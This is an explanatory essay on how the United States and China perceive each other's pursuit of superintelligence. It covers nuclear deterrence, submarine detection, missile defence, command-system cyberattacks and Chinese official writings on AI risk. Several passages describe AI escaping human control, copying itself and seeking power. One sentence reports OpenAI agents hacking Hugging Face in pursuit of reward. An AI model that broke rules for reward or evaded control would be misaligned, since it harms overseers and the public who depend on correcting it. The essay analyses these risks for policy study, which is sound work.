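# Threat perception between AI powers: how the United States and China see each other's superintelligence

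## What does it mean to feel threatened by a rival's superintelligence?

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet, but several American companies say they are trying to, and a growing body of writing on international security examines how other governments would react if one country built it well before the rest. Their reaction would depend partly on what the technology could do, and partly on what they think it could do and what they think their rivals want. Scholars of international relations study these beliefs as threat perception. The beliefs merit separate study because, as Jervis (1978) explained in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, decision makers act on how vulnerable they feel, which can differ from how vulnerable they are.

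The United States and China are the main cases. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that both countries are at the forefront of AI and have nuclear weapons, so each has a rival that might pull far ahead, and a war to stop that rival could become nuclear. The essays in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) also focus on these two countries. The same reasoning can apply to other pairs: Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because Russia cannot otherwise compete.

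Phrases such as "China fears" are shorthand for what the people in charge believe. Delaney makes the same simplification and thinks it fits China better than the United States, where private companies make many of the key decisions. But foreign governments may not separate the companies from the state. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) quote research finding that Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, by treating the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

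### The main terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. "Advanced AI" covers strong systems short of superintelligence. These thresholds matter less than the size of one country's lead over the other. Delaney points out that reaching superintelligence a week before China would not automatically give the United States supremacy, and that China would probably keep its place if its AI stayed nearly as good as America's. The worry is that a small lead could grow. If AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, the leader improves faster than its pursuers, a process that many writers call an intelligence explosion.

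A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one state to get its way against all rivals and to keep that position. How long the lead lasts matters as well as its size. Patell and Guest observe that a government that expects to catch up in a few years needs reassurance only for those years. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its opponents, for example with a cyberweapon that wrecks their infrastructure, but their nuclear weapons would still deter it from the most extreme actions. Those weapons would no longer deter a state with a "strategic monopoly."

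The restraint depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear first strike. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter set out the idea in 1958, in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*. He objected to comparing arsenals by size. One outdated bomb from an obsolete aircraft might destroy many jets and missiles on the ground, so the force that would survive a strike is what deters an attacker. Submarines and mobile launchers serve this purpose because they are hard to find. Specialists dispute whether superintelligence could find them or stop the missiles they launch.

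Jervis's article made the security dilemma a standard concept. The dilemma is that much of what a state does to make itself safer makes others less safe. In his example, Britain before the First World War needed a fleet big enough to protect its shipping, but any fleet that big could also raid coasts, stop trade and cut off colonies. Sir Edward Grey, the Foreign Secretary, told the king that a superior German fleet would let Germany conquer Britain, while no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls Grey's view half correct, since the British often forgot that German colonies and trade were vulnerable to their navy. Similarly, Rendall and colleagues note that AI could strengthen a country's cyber defences and also help it break through another country's.

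Jervis thought the security dilemma varied in strength and was weaker where states can defend themselves more easily than they can attack. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues instead that great powers always face the dilemma and that it almost invariably drives them to compete. If Rosato is right, Washington and Beijing could at best reduce their suspicion of each other's AI, whereas on Jervis's view the right technology and policies might make the dilemma manageable.

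A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, while a pre-emptive attack aims to strike before an imminent assault. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Their own proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), relies on a preventive threat that rivals will sabotage any bid for AI dominance.

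### What a state could lose

A government that calls a rival's AI a threat may mean that it threatens the ruling group's hold on power, the country's ability to govern itself on its own territory, or the country's standing among other states.

Writers often fail to separate survival from rank. Delaney counts China as "near-totally disempowered" if the Chinese Communist Party has fallen or if the People's Republic is no longer a great power. But the party could keep ruling a weaker China, and a different government could take over a China that was still a great power. American documents mix the two goals as well. The White House's *2025 National Security Strategy* puts the country's survival as "an independent, sovereign republic" first, but its introduction includes the question of how America can remain the world's strongest and richest country, which is a question of rank.

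Governments have long feared for their regimes, a fear distinct from that of conquest. Jervis explains that after the Napoleonic Wars, revolutions abroad alarmed Austria because they encouraged groups at home to upset the existing order. Britain could be relaxed about them because it was isolated and politically stable. Austria's chancellor, Metternich, later claimed a right to supervise the politics of smaller states.

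A rival could cause each loss in a different way. Its faster growth from AI might lower a country's rank without any hostile act. Its influence operations might weaken a regime without an invasion. To take away a nuclear power's independence, it would have to coerce that country and either survive or prevent its retaliation. A government can therefore trust its missiles to protect its territory and still worry about its rank or its hold on power, so a speech about losing the AI race is weak evidence that the speaker expects conquest.

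### Four beliefs behind the fear

The fear that a rival will use superintelligence to end a country's independence or overthrow its government depends on several beliefs at once. Patell and Guest list three things that America's adversaries might doubt: that a decisive advantage through AI is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, and that it would want to use it to threaten their survival. The belief that superintelligence will arrive could count as a fourth. The numbers here are invented to show how the beliefs combine.

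| What the state believes | Probability, if the beliefs above it are true | Combined probability so far |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is coming | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The rival will have it well ahead of us | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| It would overcome our defences | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| The rival would use it against us | 0.4 | 0.12 |

Each probability is conditional. The 0.5 for defences, for example, is the chance that they would fail against a rival that already had superintelligence and a long lead. Multiplying the first three gives 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.3, the chance that the rival becomes able to do its worst. Multiplying by the 0.4 for intentions gives a 0.12 chance that it becomes able and then does so, which is a very high chance of losing one's country.

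Halving any of the four probabilities halves the result, from 0.12 to 0.06. A state certain of its rival's hostility would still put the danger at 0.3, because of its doubts about the technology. A ten-point drop lowers the result more when the probability is smaller to begin with. If the probability that superintelligence is coming drops from 0.8 to 0.7, the result falls to 0.105. If the probability that the rival would use it drops from 0.4 to 0.3, the result falls to 0.09.

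Fear can also rise quickly, because one piece of news may affect several beliefs at once. Suppose a rival reveals a much stronger system than anyone expected. The state might raise its first three probabilities to 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6. The total then goes from 0.12 to about 0.19, an increase of more than 60 per cent, though no single probability has risen by more than a fifth.

Feeling threatened depends on a chain of beliefs, so a state can be in danger and still feel safe. Katzke and Futerman (2025) observe in *The Manhattan Trap* that a state would have no motive to race for superintelligence if it were unaware that the technology might be militarily decisive. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now, which lowers the risk of a preventive war but also makes them slow to notice real dangers.

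The belief about how a rival would use its superintelligence is the hardest to settle, because it concerns future choices. Jervis stresses that even leaders who are content with the status quo cannot bind their successors. However, Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage, which would almost guarantee that a state gets its way, from an "overwhelming" one, which would let it do so with almost no harm to itself. A country with only a decisive advantage might leave its rival alone, since a confrontation could reduce its trade, divert resources from its own growth, or leave a few of the rival's warheads able to hit its cities.

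Delaney has also published an estimate for a different question, whether sabotage or the threat of it will delay American AI by at least six months. He gives about 70 per cent to China expecting near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence, 60 per cent to China then acting, and 60 per cent to the United States backing down, which multiply to about 25 per cent. The 70 per cent is an outsider's confidence that Chinese leaders will come to hold a certain belief, whereas the figures in the table measure how strongly they would hold it.

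### Fear of a rival that means no harm

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) examines the threat from AI in terms of capability, intent and control. The four beliefs deal with capability and intent. Loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside the control of those who built it, is a separate reason for fear that doesn't require a hostile government. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state endangers all the others if it loses control of its AI, and also if it keeps control of a very capable system. Delaney adds that, for China, an American superintelligence that escaped and took over would be no better than American dominance.

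The system need not be hostile either. Rendall and colleagues worry most about an AI whose goals harm people as a by-product, for instance by using up resources they need. They cite the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as evidence that current systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. The incident shows that this behaviour occurs, but not how likely a superintelligence would be to escape. The political scientist James Fearon is more sceptical, asking how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, we cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a danger can be hard to conceive of without being improbable.

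A state may also fear that its rival will lose control of a superintelligence. Suppose the same state puts the chance of a disastrous loss of control in the rival's programme at 0.1 if superintelligence comes. Multiplying by the 0.8 chance that it comes gives 0.08, two-thirds of the figure for deliberate use. Proof of the rival's good intentions would not lower this risk, which would shrink only if the rival's systems became safer or the rival stopped building them. A state's own programme carries the same kind of risk, and rushing it out of fear of the rival may make that risk worse.

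### Knowing whether the rival is afraid

All these are first-order beliefs, meaning a state's beliefs about the threat that a rival's AI poses to it. A second-order belief is a state's belief about how threatened the rival feels by the state's own AI. The rival may or may not feel threatened, and the state may or may not believe that it does, which gives four possible situations.

| | We think the rival is afraid | We think the rival is not afraid |
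|---|---|---|
| **The rival is afraid** | We can recognise its defensive moves and try to reassure it | We mistake its defensive moves for aggression |
| **The rival is not afraid** | We mistake its ambition for fear and offer reassurance it does not need | We can look for its real motives |

Jervis describes how a government can miss a rival's fear. It knows that its own arms are for defence, assumes the rival knows this too, and so takes any objection as proof of bad intentions. Jervis quotes the 1949 Senate hearings on the treaty that created NATO. Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation claiming the treaty was directed against it should remember the biblical saying that the guilty flee when no one pursues them. Senator Tom Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which worries only burglars. Neither acknowledged that the Soviet Union might be frightened. With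 AI, the same mistake would lead a government to treat a rival's espionage or crash programme as a bid for dominance, and to speed up its own work in response. It might also miss signs that the frightened rival was preparing to attack.

The opposite mistake is to see fear where there is none. Jervis's example is British policy towards Hitler. Partly because of their views about the causes of the First World War, the British were inclined to think that he wanted only to settle limited and legitimate grievances, and they tried to satisfy a government that wanted far more. A state could misread a rival's AI programme in the same way, and give up an advantage to calm a fear that the rival did not have. The same mistake could also start a race. If Washington wrongly assumed that Beijing already saw superintelligence as a mortal threat and was racing towards it, an American sprint in response might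 make Beijing afraid for the first time.

Second-order beliefs can change, sometimes within a generation. By the time Jervis wrote, most American decision makers accepted that the Soviet Union might fear American aggression, and 36 per cent of military officers in one survey considered Soviet motives mainly defensive. Less than twenty years earlier, officers had disagreed only about whether the Soviets wanted to conquer the world or merely to expand.

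## Could superintelligence really overturn another state's security?

Fear of a rival's superintelligence rests partly on the beliefs that it would overcome a state's defences and that the rival would have it well before anyone else. Both beliefs are largely technical. For a state with nuclear weapons, the first depends mainly on whether superintelligence could take away its ability to retaliate.

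James Fearon doubts that superintelligence could overturn another state's security in his 2025 essay "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", part of a collection from Perry World House and RAND. He starts from the strategist Thomas Schelling's point that nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first beating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and only 7 per cent of America's population and 2 per cent of China's, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. Fearon compares older wars to wrestling matches, which depend on size and strength, and contests between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can therefore win if it cares more about the outcome. Superintelligence would change this only if it allowed one state to destroy another's whole arsenal in a first strike, or to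 block nearly every warhead fired in reply.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, reached similar conclusions in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 and explained them on the podcast 80,000 Hours. They add a third possibility, cutting the communications leaders would use to order retaliation.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

A disarming strike would have to hit silos, submarines, bombers and mobile launchers at almost the same time. Silos are fixed, and modern missiles are accurate enough to threaten them. Submarines are much harder to find because radar hardly works under water, and only low-frequency sound travels far there, arriving distorted and mixed with shipping noise. Winter-Levy points out that nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other.

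AI might find submarines by combining many weak signals, including sonar, the small magnetic disturbance from a steel hull, and faint surface wakes that satellite radar can detect. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) proposes a large constellation of radar satellites, the first of which the United States plans to launch in 2028. Other satellites would use laser pulses, which can reveal a submarine within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. Satellites would catch only glimpses, so underwater drones would have to follow each submarine.

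The other state could jam the sensors, play recordings of its submarines through underwater loudspeakers, and keep the real ones close to home, where its navy can protect them. Fearon passes on a suggestion to put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai if they could no longer hide in the oceans. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attack that missed even one would fail.

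Cold War history partly supports both sides of this argument. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt, but the American advantage never came close to making a disarming strike possible.

Mobile launchers look easier for AI to find. China parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides plenty of pictures for training image-recognition software, and American agencies already collect more satellite data than their analysts can read. An attacker would not need a launcher's exact position, because it could bombard the area where the launcher might be, and better analysis would shrink that area. The defender can cover roads with netting, build decoys, drive faster, or move at night and under cloud. Pimpale's radar satellites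 would work at night and in any weather, so moving under darkness or cloud would no longer help, but the defender could still use decoys.

Edward Geist of RAND is the most sceptical. He thinks that combining so much uncertain data may be beyond any computer. He also thinks AI may help deceivers more than searchers by acting as a "fog of war machine", as Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes. Winter-Levy is not sure he would call the problem computationally impossible. The case for deterrence doesn't depend on that claim, because the attacker has to find everything and cannot rehearse the operation.

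### Missile defence

A missile shield has to detect a launch, track perhaps hundreds of missiles moving at twenty times the speed of sound, tell warheads from decoys and hit the warheads, all in under half an hour. AI could get better at tracking missiles and telling warheads from decoys, but the latter would require reliable data about decoys, which a rival has reason to hide or to falsify in its missile tests. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but could not stop Russia's.

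A rival could also bypass missile defenses. Russia is developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo. Fearon suggests that a desperate state might smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities, as traffickers smuggle drugs. He notes that Ukraine has already smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields. To stop all of this reliably, a superintelligence would need surveillance powers that he finds hard to believe.

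Pimpale replies that missile defence has failed because of its cost. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side building missiles easily wins an arms race. He expects AI to automate most of the design, testing and paperwork in aerospace, and thinks it could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. A $100,000 interceptor against a $1 million missile would reverse the ratio, as long as the rival's own AI was too weak to lower its costs too. The leading state could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

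The ratio depends heavily on decoys. If each missile released 20 cheap decoys that the leader could not distinguish from the warhead, the leader would need 21 interceptors per missile, costing $2.1 million, and the side with the missiles would regain the advantage.

Pimpale's own cost figures also fall short of a tenfold saving. He uses the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research takes 28 to 48 per cent of spending, administration 21 to 22 per cent, and production 31 to 51 per cent. If AI made research and administration free, total costs would fall to between a third and a half of their present level. For the total to reach a tenth, production costs would also have to fall by two-thirds to four-fifths. Pimpale argues that much of production is also office work or overpriced parts, such as star trackers, which help satellites orient themselves and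 can sell for over $100,000 although their materials may cost a few thousand. That is plausible for some parts, but extending it to a whole weapons programme is a guess.

### Cyberattacks on command systems

A state that could not destroy a rival's weapons might try to stop the order to fire them. American nuclear command and control consists of more than 150 systems, including satellites that watch for launches, radars, command posts and radio links. AI is already good at finding software flaws, and a cyberattack might blind the warning systems or delay orders long enough for missiles to arrive. Winter-Levy treats cyberattack as the most uncertain part of the problem. Pimpale thinks attackers are unlikely to hack launch systems outright but could cause confusion and delay.

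The defences are mostly old. States disconnect critical systems from outside networks, run several systems on different software, and bury some command bunkers 700 metres deep, where they could survive a direct hit. Retaliation may not require new orders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, to be opened if the commander concludes that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to retaliate automatically if its leaders were dead. An attacker would also need lasting access to the rival's networks, and being discovered might start a war.

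Disconnecting a system does not protect the people who run it. Fearon admits that he has no answer to a superintelligence that could brainwash or extort officers and leaders, though he adds that nuclear weapons might not be among the top five problems in such a world. He objects to assuming that a superintelligence could do anything physics allows, since no policy could protect anyone against one.

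Some links must use radio because they connect to submarines and mobile launchers. Fearon expects that clever methods, such as combining strong encryption with printed tables of random codes, could secure these links. In December 2026, AI gave people reason to examine the encryption more closely.

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI reporting that researchers at the two companies, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government before publishing, and they did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers and rest on different mathematics.

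In July, Anthropic had reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist attacks by quantum computers, and found a better attack on a simplified version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither result affected systems in use. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the later discovery does concern algorithms in use and called it new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He saw no immediate threat and expected the problem to remain "the domain of national security".

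American agencies also gave both a warning and a reassurance. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* reports that the National Security Agency described a "significant threat". On 2 December the agency urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* explains that these systems include military command and control and weapons. On the same day, the agency and two other US bodies said in a joint statement that AI advances posed no immediate and widespread threat to current cryptography.

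There is no public evidence that anyone can now read or forge nuclear orders, and Global Times' *AI turns flaw-hunting into a contest over national data security* reports that nobody has broken a widely used algorithm. The discovery still put Washington ahead of other governments. It knew of the weaknesses early, while Britain heard through classified channels and most other states learned from public announcements that left out the details. Everyone can use the new standards, but replacing equipment is slow. The two companies aim to finish in the first half of 2027, whereas Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030. The printed codes Fearon suggests would be safe from this sort of attack if each was random, matched the message in length and was used only once, because such a cipher leaves no pattern for any intelligence to find.

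### The arithmetic of retaliation

Even a very good attack leaves a serious risk of retaliation. Suppose a state has 300 warheads, an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one before launch, and the attacker's missile defence has a 90 per cent chance of stopping each survivor. Each warhead then has a 0.1 per cent chance of arriving (1 per cent times 10 per cent). If each warhead's fate is independent of the others, the chance that none arrives is 0.999 to the power of 300, or about 74 per cent, which leaves about a 26 per cent chance that at least one does.

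With the same missile defence, the attacker would need about a 99.97 per cent chance of destroying each warhead to reduce the risk to 1 per cent. It could not learn from any realistic test whether its chance was 99.97 per cent or only 99 per cent.

Treating each warhead's survival as independent is a strong assumption. Warheads share submarines, software and chains of command, so many would survive or be lost together. The table shows how the result changes if they do.

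| Assumption | Chance that at least one arrives | Average number arriving |
|---|---|---|
| Every warhead's fate is independent | 26% | 0.3 |
| The same, but the attacker has no missile defence | 95% | 3 |
| Missile defence works or fails as a whole, with a 90% chance of working | 10% | 0.3 |
| Three submarines carry 100 warheads each, and each submarine has a 99% chance of being sunk | 3% | 0.3 |
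| As in the first row, but with a 10% chance that a hidden flaw in the attack lets half the warheads survive | 33% | 1.8 |

When warheads survive or are destroyed together, the attacker is less likely to suffer any retaliation but will suffer more if it comes. In the case of the three submarines, the chance of retaliation is only 3 per cent, but about ten warheads would arrive if a submarine escaped, so the average stays at 0.3 warheads.

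The hidden flaw is worse for the attacker because it raises both numbers. It could be a decoy that fools every sensor at once, or malware that doesn't work on the real network. An attacker that has never run the operation cannot rule out such a flaw, and a 10 per cent allowance for it may be too low. A weakness shared across the defender's forces would help the attacker. If a single cyberattack had an 80 per cent chance of blocking every launch order, the original 26 per cent would fall to about 5. A state can guard against this by using different kinds of launchers, software and communications, so that no single failure disables them all.

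Strategists disagree about how much it matters whether a few warheads or many get through. Many academics hold that a few warheads on cities would be so devastating that the rest of the calculation is irrelevant. The American government has long pursued damage limitation, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Winter-Levy calls this a political question. For a leader who accepts damage limitation, AI could make a first strike more tempting well before it could make one safe.

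### Weapons, growth and subversion

A new means of killing a rival's population, such as an AI-designed pathogen or an AI-controlled drone swarm, would add to what nuclear weapons can already do, but it would leave the rival able to retaliate. A state that released a pathogen would also have to keep its own people from catching it. Fearon thinks human genetic variation would make it hard to design a pathogen that targets only one population, though he does not dismiss the risk. He worries more about terrorists than about governments, which have reasons to restrain themselves and each other. Vaccines and controls on access to dangerous models would help against both.

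He expects AI to favour defenders on the battlefield, because attackers still have to cross open ground under more accurate fire. He makes an exception for territory that a nuclear power would not risk annihilation to keep. Early use of drones helped Azerbaijan to take Nagorno-Karabakh, and better targeting could help China to disable American forces in the Western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Defenders can respond by hiding and dispersing their conventional missiles as they do their nuclear ones. A state could therefore lose something important to a rival's AI even if its survival were not at stake.

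Rapid growth in one state would affect a rival's rank before its safety. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic power and still cannot make it give up its nuclear weapons. But they never used their wealth to build tens of thousands of interceptors or fill the oceans with drones, and a much richer state could try. A country that is falling behind can keep its deterrent if it can pay for more decoys and launchers as fast as the leader pays for ways to defeat them.

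The sceptical argument is strong on invasion and nuclear blackmail but much weaker on subversion, against which nuclear weapons help least. Subversion also bears directly on the Chinese leadership's hold on power. A threat to answer propaganda with a nuclear strike would be hard to believe, and the target might not know who was behind the campaign. The attacker would need to persuade huge numbers of people, or the few whose loyalty keeps a government in office. Fearon calls such mass persuasion a "God-like power" and considers it fanciful. He expects AI propaganda to spread distrust and division instead, as social media already does. Governments can control information, and open societies can try to rebuild trust in their institutions, but neither remedy is as dependable as a hidden nuclear-armed submarine.

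### Countermeasures take time

Much of the disagreement about the nuclear routes is over timing. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress turns into military advantage with how fast the threatened state adapts. If the advantage comes faster, the threatened state is exposed for a time. Lalwani agrees that a very rapid takeoff, in which AI went from below human level to far above it within weeks or months, could change their conclusions about deterrence.

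The kind of advance also matters, because advances that need less construction give a rival less warning. Everyone would see thousands of new satellites, and a rival would have time to respond. Software that finds launchers in data the leader already holds might be invisible, and so might cyber capabilities.

The leading state would also be slow to act. Its armed forces would need to test the system, change their plans and rehearse thousands of steps without alerting the rival. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that reported the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon, and would then risk the country's survival on that report. The United States was the only nuclear power for several years after 1945 but did not attack the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders thought the public would not tolerate it. Pimpale answers that more precise, lower-yield weapons might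 cut the deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands, which could weaken that reluctance.

Countermeasures bring their own dangers even if they preserve deterrence. Faster launchers have more accidents. A government that fears losing contact with its forces may let junior officers decide when to fire, which makes an unauthorised launch more likely. Fearon accepts that such changes may be risky, but he doubts that a leader would launch a planned first strike because the odds had improved somewhat. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will shoot first.

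### How large could a lead become?

The case for a large lead depends on a possible intelligence explosion, and Rendall and colleagues think coding agents may already show its early stages. They quote the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who forecast that "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade seems likely" if development continues unchecked. At ten times the normal speed, a six-month lead would equal five years of ordinary progress. In a 2023 survey of AI experts, more than half gave at least a 50% chance that technology would advance more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

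Those five years would advance ideas more than weapons, because it takes time to build factories and for armed forces to learn to use new weapons. A six-month lead might therefore pose a danger through cyberattacks and intelligence analysis long before it produced a working missile shield.

China is close enough to benefit from fast following, which means copying methods that the leader has proved will work. The size of the gap depends on the task. According to Global Times, Chen Libo, a security engineer at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, said that Chinese models do well on clearly defined security tests but have ground to make up on harder work, such as finding bugs in mature, widely used software. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 researchers in Finland and China credited Chinese models with helping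 to find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical, in technologies meant to protect data against future computers. That was about four months after Anthropic announced its attack on HAWK, but the interval is only a loose indication of the gap, because the number of flaws doesn't show how hard each one was to find.

The December discoveries also suggest that one developer does not hold a capability alone for long. Two competing companies found weaknesses separately, within months of each other. In their statement, they warn that "American labs are not the only research labs." But both companies are American, and neither has released the models that made the discoveries, so a comparison of public models could understate the American lead.

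The pursuer could close the gap faster by stealing the leader's model than by doing its own research. A trained model is a file, and a spy who copied it would give the pursuer all the leader's progress up to that day. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues believe espionage would make any advantage short-lived. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have tightened security around their most capable models.

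Stolen model weights are useful only to a country with the computing power to run them. A thief with a fifth of the leader's chips could run a fifth as many copies of the model, and the leader, with more AI researchers, would probably pull ahead again. Chips also limit the leader, because its AI researchers need them for experiments as well as to run. Its lead might therefore grow more slowly than its number of AI researchers.

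The danger of a lead of a given length depends on how quickly the other side can counter it. A country can put up netting and build simple decoys within months, but developing a new class of submarines takes many years. Britain relies entirely on submarines for its nuclear deterrent, so a breakthrough in finding them would leave it exposed for longer than China or Russia, which also have launchers they can hide on land.

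## What does China's leadership fear from American AI?

When China's security minister wrote about AI in September 2026, he put the dangers of subversion and hackers in the power grid first. Nuclear weapons do little to protect a government from either. It is harder to establish whether Chinese leaders also fear an American superintelligence. They complain that the United States uses its lead in AI against China, and they have begun to warn that AI could escape human control. But a leader could hold both views without believing that American superintelligence would end the Communist Party's rule or China's standing as a great power.

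Official Chinese texts differ in authority. Xi Jinping sets the party line in his speeches, and lower officials quote them as instructions. *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, and *People's Daily*, its newspaper, explain that line to members. A minister's signed article has his ministry's authority, but he also has the ministry's budget and powers to defend. Regulators publish frameworks to tell companies which dangers to prepare for. Professors and business newspapers can disagree more freely, so they are a better guide to informed opinion than to the leadership's views. Officials at every level also know that foreign governments read what they publish, so it may differ from what they tell each other.

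### Chen Yixin's article

On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, published an article on AI in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine of China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Lily Kuo of the *New York Times* described it as the most detailed and most senior account so far of how Beijing sees AI's security risks (republished in Spanish by Infobae). The article appeared just as the Foreign Ministry was accusing American companies of exaggerating the technology's dangers. Chen began by calling AI the main battlefield of global technological competition and a new arena for rivalry between great powers (Caixin, *State Security Minister Chen Yixin Writes on AI Governance*, 2026).

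The first risk on Chen's list is that people will abuse AI to attack China politically. JRJ's *China's Minister of State Security: AI Development Brings Six Major Risks* (2026) reproduces the list, which says that "hostile forces" of all kinds and others with ulterior motives abuse deepfakes, AI-written text and automated commenters to produce political rumours cheaply and in bulk. Chen says they are waging "public-opinion war" and "cognitive war" on China and directly threatening its political, institutional and ideological security. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) conveys this correctly, quoting a warning about abusive use of AI by adversaries. Some press summaries said that Chen had warned of "runaway" AI, the fear among some American researchers that a system will escape its makers, but the Chinese wording does not support that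 reading.

None of the six risks involves an AI acting against its developers' wishes. The closest the article comes is a remark that opaque algorithms and automated decisions make it hard to say who is responsible when something goes wrong. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke points out in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* that the article does not mention human extinction.

Chinese officials use "political security" to mean, above all, the party's hold on power. *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) describes the worry that networks of AI accounts could produce persuasive, human-sounding argument so cheaply that they would endanger that hold. Chen was therefore writing about a threat to the regime's survival from tools that already exist. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave Kuo the example of a deepfaked announcement by Xi, which could spread chaos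 before anyone corrected it.

An American promise of restraint with superintelligence would do little to reduce this kind of fear. The party applies the phrase "hostile forces" to exiles and dissidents as well as foreign governments, and any of them could make a deepfake with a modest model, including a Chinese one. The party also becomes more exposed as it succeeds in spreading the technology. Chen put the number of Chinese users of AI products at over 500 million by June 2026.

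His second risk concerns American AI much more directly. He named two models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a new stage in which attackers find software flaws on an industrial scale and AI fights AI. Some countries and organisations, he wrote, can already find flaws in bulk, link them automatically into a route of attack and carry out complex hacks. He saw serious hidden dangers for the information systems that run China's critical infrastructure. The week before, according to Kuo, a small team of researchers in California had revealed a hacking tool that could take over millions of accounts on WeChat, China's most popular messaging app.

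Chen also expects AI to help foreign spy agencies trawl the internet, mine data and build profiles of individuals. Some Chinese users make the agencies' work easier by putting sensitive material into foreign AI products. Kuo describes a case in which such material may have reached an American company through a Chinese one. Anthropic said in September that the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI had been redirecting its users' queries to Claude, and that these included video surveillance linked to the Chinese military and proprietary information from prominent Chinese technology companies.

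Chen's evidence on warfare came from the American and Israeli war on Iran, in which AI combined intelligence, identified targets and supported commanders' decisions. He concluded that AI was moving from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, and that whoever could sense, judge and strike more accurately would hold the initiative. A government that believes this has reason to fear losing a war over Taiwan. But Chen did not suggest that AI could find China's missile submarines or launchers, so the threat he described falls short of a disarming strike that would threaten China's survival.

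Chen Yixin's remedies are largely domestic. According to *China's State Security Minister Chen Yixin Names Six Major AI Risks*, in Singapore's Lianhe Zaobao, he wants firm party leadership, a platform for supervising AI, better monitoring and early warning, faster construction of data centres, shared pools of data, and more research on chips, development software and basic theory. He would probably ask for something more drastic if he thought a rival was about to acquire an irresistible weapon. But his choice of dangers may reflect his job as much as the leadership's private ranking, because a security minister gains influence when colleagues see AI as a problem of foreign enemies and domestic control.

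### Warnings about losing control

Other parts of the Chinese state began writing about AI that escapes human control two years before Chen's article. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes a safety framework that experts issued in September 2024 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. In it, the experts said they could not rule out a future AI that obtained resources on its own, copied itself, became self-aware, sought power and might compete with humans for control.

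The September 2025 version went further, describing an AI that makes a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence and then begins to gather resources and power. It also added a principle about preventing loss of control. An expert commentary on the regulator's website later explained that the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

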